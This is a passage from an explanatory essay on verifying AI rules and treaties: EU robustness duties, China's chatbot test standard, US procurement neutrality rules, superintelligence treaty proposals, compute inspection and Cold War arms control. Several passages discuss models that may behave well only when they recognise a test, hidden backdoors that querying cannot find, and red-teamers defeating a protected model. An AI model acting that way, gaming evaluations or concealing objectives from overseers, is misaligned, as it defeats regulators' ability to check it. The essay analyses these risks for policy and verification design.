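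The same regulation added a rule about resisting misuse, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. On its face, this requires a safeguard that works against people who try to get round it, and most of the 12 defences in the 2025 study failed to do that. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, set a less strict standard, under which safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A developer can test whether a safeguard does this, because anyone can recognise the forbidden output.

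### Is the open wording a strength?

Supporters of Article 15 can argue that its vagueness is deliberate. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated many products, such as toys and machinery, by putting general safety requirements in the law and leaving the details to technical standards. Experts can revise a standard in a few years, whereas amending a law requires another round of negotiation between governments and the Parliament. A duty tied to the state of the art also becomes more demanding as the science improves, without a vote.

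General wording lets the Act cover new kinds of attack. When the Commission proposed it in 2021, few people were worried about instructions hidden in a document that an AI system would read. Paragraph 5 still covers them, because it refers generally to outsiders who alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A law that listed the attacks of 2021 and set a pass mark for each would already be out of date, and providers would have trained their models to pass. General wording also allows the required level of robustness to differ between a tool that reorders a queue and one that decides who gets treated.

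The law's wording was meant to be supplemented by technical standards, which are late. Until they arrive, each provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means. For most of the uses that become subject to the duties in December 2027, including hiring, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, and no outside body has to check the system before sale. A national authority can investigate afterwards. In the meantime, the same company interprets the requirement and decides whether it has met it, which isn't verification in any useful sense.

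A duty of robustness that grows with the science stays weak while the science is weak. A provider could install the best published defence against attacks on language models and still have a system that a determined attacker can beat nine times out of ten. Teichmann thought the Act could be read as either allowing or forbidding such a system. The Act's open wording doesn't settle the question, and may hide the disagreement until the first serious case.

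Tamponi and colleagues propose combining general standards, which would fix the vocabulary and principles, with more specific ones, which would identify the risks and suitable tests for particular fields. A public collection of methods, to which providers could add, would keep both up to date. This would work well for accidents. For example, a standard for brain scan software could use existing methods to specify the metric, the scanners and patient groups to include in tests, and the largest tolerable fall in performance.

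For attacks, a standard could usefully specify the protections around the model, such as limits on repeated attempts, checks on where data came from, human review, and restrictions on what the model can do without permission. Officials could inspect all of these. No provider could honestly claim to meet a standard that required the model itself to resist all attacks. Without any standard, the seller of a CV screener will have to decide for itself what Article 15 requires, then sign a declaration in December 2027 that its product complies.

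## What happens when governments test a model's values?

China and the United States both have rules about the values a model's answers should express. China requires public chatbots to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of officially promoted ideals such as patriotism and harmony. American federal agencies are supposed to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Both rules literally concern a model's dispositions, but in practice Chinese assessors ask the model a sample of questions and read the company's records, while American officials mostly read the vendor's documents.

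### How China gave up on "true and accurate"

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required generated content to reflect the core socialist values and "be true and accurate".

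Lawyers and researchers doubted that anyone could comply with the draft rules. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023) wrote in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that confident falsehoods seemed unavoidable in language models. They also questioned a rule that gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, because developers struggle to trace such content to its origin or train it away. Kimball Chen objected in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* that models learn patterns in text, not which statements are true. Chen added that the draft didn't define truth, so it was unclear whether an incomplete answer could be true.

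The final rules, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. The full text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more so |
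| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Services must uphold core socialist values |

Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*, attribute the retreat from "true and accurate" to the critics. Seven Chinese scholars had also proposed the narrower security assessment, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023). Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, see the episode as a sign that Chinese rule-making is less top-down than outsiders assume. But the comments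 were probably not the only reason for the retreat. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* points out that Chinese companies were racing to catch up with OpenAI while American export controls limited their supply of chips.

The government therefore stopped requiring a result that nobody could guarantee and instead required developers to try to achieve it. It kept the ban on certain political content, although no developer could guarantee compliance with that either. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, called this the "political alignment problem". Censors used to block search terms and web pages, but a chatbot composes a new answer to each question, and a list of banned keywords can't anticipate them all. The Interim Measures did not specify how often a model could fail, but later technical standards did.

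### The official test

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, according to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Eight of them, including incitement to subvert the state and harm to the national image, concern the core socialist values. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of copyright and privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The test uses three question banks.

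| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks, 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to answer some political questions. The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering.

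Providers of services that could shape public opinion carry out the security assessment themselves and register their algorithms with the authorities. The standard is mainly for them, but regulators and outside testing bodies can also use it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which covers their products.

The pass mark is an average, so a model could probably pass even if it failed every question on one topic. Suppose the first bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion, and the second has 500, including the minimum of 20. A model could fail all 50 and answer all 20, which is 2.5 per cent of the first bank and 4 per cent of the second, and would probably still pass if it did well on everything else. No Chinese regulator would knowingly accept such a model, but the overall score would not reveal the problem.

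Testers must update the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on old questions. But the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. It doesn't appear to require them to keep those questions separate from the ones in the official test.

Assessors check the less visible requirements from records. For accuracy, they look for evidence that the provider has adopted technical measures to improve it. Providers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors, so assessors look for a detection method and records of its use. These records show only that the provider looked, since someone who can only query the model would not find backdoors like those Goldwasser and colleagues designed.

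CSET's editors doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Truth and neutrality in American procurement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It governs only what federal agencies buy. Its complaints include an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles.

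The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

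The requirement that models "shall be truthful" resembles one China had dropped two years earlier. But the order also required the White House budget office, OMB, to allow for "technical limitations" in its guidance to agencies. Vendors could meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing documents, such as the standing instructions they give the model. Agencies were to avoid asking for model weights where practicable.

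The guidance came out in December as OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

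Only the last of these deals directly with truth or neutrality, and it takes effect only after the agency has the model. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. In one test, the vendor sends the model pairs of prompts on political topics and compares the answers. The guidance doesn't require agencies to ask for these results or run any tests themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

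An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay to remove the model. But the agency would first have to establish that the model had violated a principle, and people disagree about what neutrality means. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that, because the criteria are contestable, the order turns federal contracts into a tool for disciplining developers whose politics the government dislikes. The order does name one side's ideas, DEI, as its example of dogma, though OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle.

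Researchers who measure neutrality must first define it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, gave the language models that judged the articles a definition adapted from Wikipedia's own neutrality policy. It then repeated part of the comparison without the definition, in case it had favoured Wikipedia. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark whose description cites the executive order, takes a narrower approach and checks whether a model gives the same facts to people from different demographic groups.

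OMB could have adopted a test like one of these, but it would then have had to decide which answers were neutral. Relying on documents avoids an official list of correct opinions, which is an advantage in a country that protects free speech. But an agency can follow the guidance fully and still learn almost nothing about how the model handles politics.

The two governments' demands can also conflict. OMB suggests that agencies may ask whether a vendor modified its model to comply with another government's rules. A developer that trained its model to pass the Chinese test would have to answer yes.

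### How tested models behave elsewhere

The American guidance has no pass-or-fail test, so most of the evidence about approved models comes from Chinese models. The models in the following studies were released before the current standard took effect, when an earlier document required nearly the same test.

A model's behaviour can change with the language of the question. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and the West about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They looked for outright refusals and for answers that left out or played down important facts. They found some of both in models from all three places, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's own country. So a model's answers in Chinese are a poor guide to its answers in English. The Chinese standard requires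 test questions in every language a service supports, but it sets no minimum number for each language.

A model's answer can also differ from the reasoning that produced it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to comment in Chinese on 646 politically sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned only an error message. In other cases, the model's written reasoning contained sensitive material that its final answer omitted or reworded, a difference that scoring only the final answers would not reveal.

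Changes in wording can have effects that political tests would not measure. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 per cent. CrowdStrike suggested that this was an accidental side effect of political training, not deliberate sabotage. The official question banks would be unlikely to reveal it, because insecure code is not one of the 31 risks.

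Later training can change the behavior that a test measured. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer the questions the original avoided. Under the Chinese standard, providers should reassess a model after important updates, but the standard can't bind foreign companies that retrain the downloaded weights for users abroad.

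### Are outputs all a regulator needs?

Defenders of output tests can reply that a chatbot affects the public only through its answers. If those answers are acceptable, a censor in Beijing or a procurement officer in Washington has no obvious reason to care what produced them. Anyone with access to a model can also repeat an output test, while few people can examine the model's weights and fewer would agree on what the weights show.

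Testing chatbots for what they say is reasonable because their failures are mostly small and visible, users can report them, and the provider can correct the model afterwards. China's pass mark reflects this reasoning, since it allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000.

The defence requires the test questions to resemble real use and the remaining failures to be tolerable. CrowdStrike's result shows how the first condition can fail without any deception by the model. The model might have passed every political test and still have written worse code for a power station in Tibet. If a model has a hidden objective, both conditions can fail, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test, and a 10 per cent failure rate would be intolerable if the failures were sabotage.

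Regulators could also look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal activations of two models to find features that one has and the other lacks. The researchers found a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Alibaba's Qwen3, and labelled both "Chinese government alignment". They used 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, to measure how the features affected the models' answers.

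The method needs the models' weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published theirs, but OMB tells agencies to avoid requesting weights. The researchers also knew which questions to ask about Chinese politics, but they might not have known which questions would reveal a hidden objective.

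## Which AI treaty proposals depend on proof of safety?

Governments that test chatbots at home can order a company to hand over its records, but they have no such power over a rival state. Proposals for international limits on AI therefore mostly cover things that inspectors could count, such as chips and data centres. But many of these proposals would keep the limits in place until experts agree that more advanced AI is safe or controllable, and no inspector can yet confirm that it is.

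### Five proposals

The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Pollsters can measure public support. The institute's own polling found 64 per cent in agreement and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or on what evidence.

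A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress had asked the institute for concrete proposals, and admits, "We are not policy experts". The drafters adapted many clauses from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

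The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings, held since 2023, between leading researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the researchers wrote a statement proposing red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. It should also not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. In a second statement, written in Venice that September, the researchers added that developers should have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines.

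In September 2025 three research organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They left the choice of red lines to governments, but urged them to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away.

The newest proposal comes from Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister. In September 2026 he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called it the "Manchester Compact" and named four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report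 incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Burnham the day before. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's statement that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. Officials could use documents and visits to check developers' openness and outside experts' access. But if negotiators made "AI does what we want" a condition of release, they would be demanding something that Burnham's own advisers had told him nobody can guarantee. The institute plans to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports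 that Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that such an agreement will require the United States and China.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift the restriction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Not stated |
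| MIRI draft | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | Agreement to change the treaty or its limits | The United States and China |
| International Dialogues | Systems that might cross a red line | A developer's demonstration that its system will not | The developer's own government |
| Call for red lines | Whatever governments choose | Not stated | Governments |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | G20 governments |

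The restrictions proposed by the International Dialogues require a developer to show that its system lacks certain properties. The MIRI draft restricts computing power instead, so it does not require this proof.

Other drafts are also based on computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a treaty under which models above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and national safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Because development would continue unless an institute objected, the institute would not need proof of safety, but it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

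### Limits that inspectors could measure

The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

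These numbers fit together. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week, but for the banned amount they would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

An inspector who counts the chips at a small site can therefore rule out a banned run there within the past year without examining any model. The claim that no such run took place is also an absence claim, but the inspector can settle it with arithmetic.

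The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the draft treats anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

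The main weakness of a compute limit is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, but this ban is far harder to check than the compute limit. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview many of them. But they concede that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

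### How rival states could check each other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examine how the United States and China might verify such limits when either could use a state's full resources to cheat. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country uses its declared chips only as it says it does, and that it has no large stock of undeclared ones. The table gives the reports' assessments of the main methods at the time.

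| Method | What it would verify | Readiness | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and cameras | The number of declared chips, and that they stay in place | Inspectors could start at once | Needs entry to data centres and misses hidden ones |
| Features built into chips | A chip's location, or a record of its work | Some security features are common, but stronger ones need research | A state might extract the chip's secret key or tamper with its design |
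| Devices that read traffic between chips | That the chips did only the declared work | One version might take under two years to design and test | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and repeat runs | That declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat the work |
| Limits on data links | That separate groups of chips are not training one large model | Needs small changes to existing technology | Developers may learn to train over slower links |
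| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Ready, with precedents | Staff may be loyal, or good liars |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Already in use | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |
| Evaluation on secure chips | That the model tested is the model in use | Basic versions were expected soon | The chips may not resist a state's hackers, and good tests are lacking for many properties |
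| A trusted AI evaluator | Complex properties of secret code and models | Depends on future progress in AI | Both sides must trust the evaluator |

Servers in known places could confirm a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying a reply could only make the chip seem further away. But the chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could use another device to answer in the chip's place.

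Checking what the chips do is more difficult. A data centre running 10,000 H100s at full speed for 90 days could perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations, or 77 times the MIRI limit, so inspectors would have to account for 98.7 per cent of that capacity to rule out a banned run. If 100 such sites could secretly work together, inspectors would have to account for 99.987 per cent of their combined capacity. Limiting data links would reduce this problem. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow outside connection, which could carry written answers to users but not the much larger volumes of data needed for joint training.

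Most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, since inspectors who can enter a building and install cameras don't need sophisticated chips. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect the chip-based methods and attached devices to remain evadable until engineers make substantial progress.

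The MIRI draft's inspections also have a political weakness, because the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council calling for an inspection, up to 20 times a year. But the council acts by consensus, and those two countries would at first be its only members. A veto would look suspicious, though, and both countries would also be watching each other with satellites and spies.

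All these methods check whether a country follows a technical rule. Baker and colleagues warn that someone still has to show that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, inspectors might confirm that a model scored below the permitted level on a test of dangerous abilities, but the test might not measure the danger well. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case for each dangerous system. They used training computation instead because they thought researchers understood AI safety too poorly to analyse such a requirement.

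### Could a trusted AI do the inspecting?

An AI evaluator could inspect secrets that neither government would show to a human inspector. The two governments would agree on a model, run it on a secure computer with access to one side's code and weights, and let it report only whether that side had broken a rule. They would then erase everything else. In principle, the evaluator could check properties far more complex than a chip count.

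Using the evaluator to certify another model's alignment would be circular, because each government would first have to be confident that the evaluator itself had no backdoor or hidden objective, and nobody can yet confirm that about a frontier model. The evaluator could still be useful for narrower jobs, such as comparing code with a declared training run, because both governments could first test it on examples where they knew the right answer.

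Scher and Thiergart also discuss building models that refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. If AI systems did most of the research, a state might struggle to find the labour to cheat. They think building such models is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for future models, "akin to the general AI alignment problem". A government would also need to know that its rival had not trained a second copy without the refusal.

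### Koonin's objection

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any treaty could restrain AI development. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. He argues that anyone can copy model weights in seconds, much of the knowledge is public, and a data centre training a language model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. He concludes that people could develop AI even in a bedroom.

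Koonin is right about the view from outside, but he exaggerates in suggesting that frontier training could happen in a bedroom. One of his examples is a model with 70 billion weights. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with a model of that size, takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That would take 16 H100s more than 12 years. A developer could rent a much larger cluster, as Koonin suggests, but the chips would be in a data centre, where the treaty would put inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC manufactures them on machines made only by ASML, which gives governments a physical supply chain to monitor. Koonin's objection will be stronger if better methods let people train dangerous models on much less hardware.

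Koonin also argues that states obey agreements when compliance is easy and break them when it is not. AI brings military power and better medicine, so both generals and doctors would resist a long pause. He thinks democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional. This last point depends on his view of verification, because a state with foreign inspectors in its data centres would have fewer chances to cheat.

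*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to partly address the question of self-interest. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind, which at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If both pause, each gains from a lower risk of catastrophe without losing ground to the other. Each is still tempted to advance in secret, so the pause is worthwhile only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than either side gains from cooperating.

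The monitoring has to improve over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six, leaving the leader little time to respond. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Cooperation would last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

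These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. They also assume that chip stocks keep growing, though a treaty that monitors chip factories might slow that growth. But they support part of Koonin's case, since a pause that serves both countries today may not serve both in three years. One proposal that Gan examines, Plan A from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a five-year pause.

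Koonin would limit agreements to narrow subjects, such as AI-designed biological weapons and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. But by his own argument, inspectors would struggle to detect someone using a model to design a pathogen, because using a model takes far less hardware than training it. His best example, screening orders for synthetic DNA, works because it checks the orders rather than the model. Koonin acknowledges that the historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the same institution, draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War and favours a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

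### Who would lift the ban, and on what evidence?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending their proposed halt, including an alignment research field with a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. These conditions appear in their report but not in the treaty's articles, which give the agreement unlimited duration. The United States and China could relax it whenever both agreed, with or without evidence, and either could keep it in force by refusing. Ending the halt is therefore legally a political decision, although the drafters hope it will be based on proof.

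A long record of success under the ban would also leave open whether the methods work on more capable models. Researchers could train and study only models below the limit, and Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear in more capable ones. The ban would prevent anyone from testing the methods on those models directly.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares exit conditions for such agreements. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed. Finke rates progress in safety research and preparedness as the most accurate condition, with "medium" verifiability. "Medium" seems too high for alignment, because governments would first have to agree on what counts as progress. They could appoint a council of experts to estimate the overall risk, but the council might weigh dangers differently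 from the governments. Finke therefore also considers asking the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems chosen in advance.

A practical test could mislead the council too. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none found an approach that produced harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

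Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, rather than choosing a test now. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. If the United States and China still disagreed after five years about whether anyone could build superintelligence safely, the MIRI draft would keep the ban in force, while Finke's treaty could expire.

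## How did arms control treaties deal with what could not be verified?

Cold War arms control negotiators also wanted to limit things that the other side could hide. Sometimes they left those things out of the treaty, sometimes they counted something visible instead, and once they banned a whole kind of weapon with no means of checking compliance. The people now drafting AI treaties have copied clauses from several of these agreements, which had very different results.

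### Seven inspections or three

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect large explosions in the air or under water, but an underground test could be mistaken for a small earthquake. That summer, scientists from both blocs had agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten on ships could monitor a ban if inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors.

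According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American delegation then presented calculations showing that a country could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The Soviet delegation dismissed the calculations as an attempt to avoid an agreement. The number of inspections allowed on Soviet territory each year came to symbolise the dispute.

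| Date | The United States and Britain wanted | The Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of unexplained tremors | 3 |
| 1962 | Fewer than before | None |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Some participants thought five was the logical compromise, but neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, felt politically secure enough to propose it.

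A simple example shows what was at stake. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, three visits would catch at least one test 27 per cent of the time, five visits 42 per cent and seven visits 53 per cent. Over three years, the figures would rise to 62, 80 and 90 per cent. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but the difference mattered less the longer the treaty lasted. (The two sides had not agreed how an inspection would work either, so a compromise on the number might not have been enough.)

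In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections because he believed the inspectors would spy. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that when the Americans denied this, he compared them to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and not the bacon. The negotiators then agreed in ten days on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no inspections and allowed underground testing to continue.

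Fallout fell sharply, but testing continued. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 600 tests worldwide by the end of 1963 and about 1,450 afterwards, most of them underground. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising an aggressive underground programme. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible tests.

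Even the limited treaty had a clause that was awkward to enforce, a ban on underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which the superpowers avoided criticising each other in public over possible breaches, even though they could sometimes detect violations.

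### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

Khrushchev's worry about spies is central to one theory of why rivals seldom limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected side.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, a secret effort costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success leaves the cheat better off by $G$ than getting caught would. The deal itself creates a benefit $S$, which the other side can use to reward compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the deal can deter secret cheating only if

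$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

The left side is the chance of detecting cheating, multiplied by what the cheating state then loses. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose that $S$ is 10, $G$ is 50 and $k$ is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it about 33 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the required detection rate rises to about 87 per cent. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

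Inspections raise $\tau$, but they may also show inspectors where the inspected state is weak. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will refuse to open up that far. If it accepts only enough inspection for a 60 per cent chance of detection, a deal is possible at the 33 per cent requirement but not at the 87 per cent one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this security problem a deal would always be possible in their model, because inspectors could look wherever they needed to.

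Iraq illustrates the problem. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors who learned enough to confirm that the programmes had ended would also have learned a lot about how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of the most sensitive sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

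Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The test ban gives them some support, since Kennedy feared opposition in Congress and from the weapons laboratories. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the other side won't accept the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. That is plausible for the test ban, although some American opponents also wanted to keep testing for its own sake.

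### Counting silos

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, avoided inspections by limiting missile silos, which satellites could see. In 1964 the superpowers had failed to agree on a missile freeze because the United States wanted extensive inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. By 1972 each could count the other's silos from space.

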